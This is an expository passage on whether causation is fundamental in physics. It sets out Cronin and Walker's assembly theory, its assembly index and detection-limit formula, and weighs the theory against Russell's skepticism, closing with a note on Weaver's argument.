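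Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, disagree with Russell and treat causation as a basic physical property of objects. In their assembly theory, each joining of two existing structures counts as one causal step. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of steps needed to build it from basic units, if anything already built can be reused. The string ABABABAB has an index of 3, because one can join A to B, then AB to AB, then ABAB to ABAB. The string ABCDEFGH has an index of 7, and the drug Taxol has an index of 23.

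The number of possible objects grows so quickly with each step that undirected chemistry should produce hardly any copies of a particular complex molecule. Cronin and Walker estimate the highest index that one could expect to detect without selection as

⌊ln(N/M) / ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

where N is the number of objects in the sample, M is the smallest number of copies an instrument can detect, b is the number of new structures possible at each step, and the brackets mean rounding down. With N = 10²⁰, M = 10⁴ and b = 12, the limit is 13. This agrees with measurements of non-living samples, but only because Cronin and Walker chose b to fit them.

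A large quantity of a molecule like Taxol is good evidence that something complicated, such as a living cell, made it. But the molecule's assembly index does not record how it was made. Cronin and Walker say that the index is independent of an object's history, and that a molecule's quantum state contains the information needed to calculate it. They also infer which joins are possible by breaking objects apart and assuming, from the symmetry of physical law, that the process can be reversed. The direction from parts to whole comes from their axiom that the parts must exist first. Russell could accept all their measurements and still deny that the joins are causes.

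Cronin and Walker's theory does not support the view that wholes affect their parts, because it treats top-down causation as a feature of some descriptions and not as fundamental. It does challenge micro-determination, since they hold that the future is open and that determinism emerges only where selection has preserved stable structures. The measurements do not test that claim, because a limit on the complexity of molecules that form without life is equally likely whether or not the micro facts fix the entire future.

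Whether fundamental physics involves causation is still disputed. In *Causation in Physics*, Weaver (2025) argues from the success of experimental physics that some of the best physical theories require causation.
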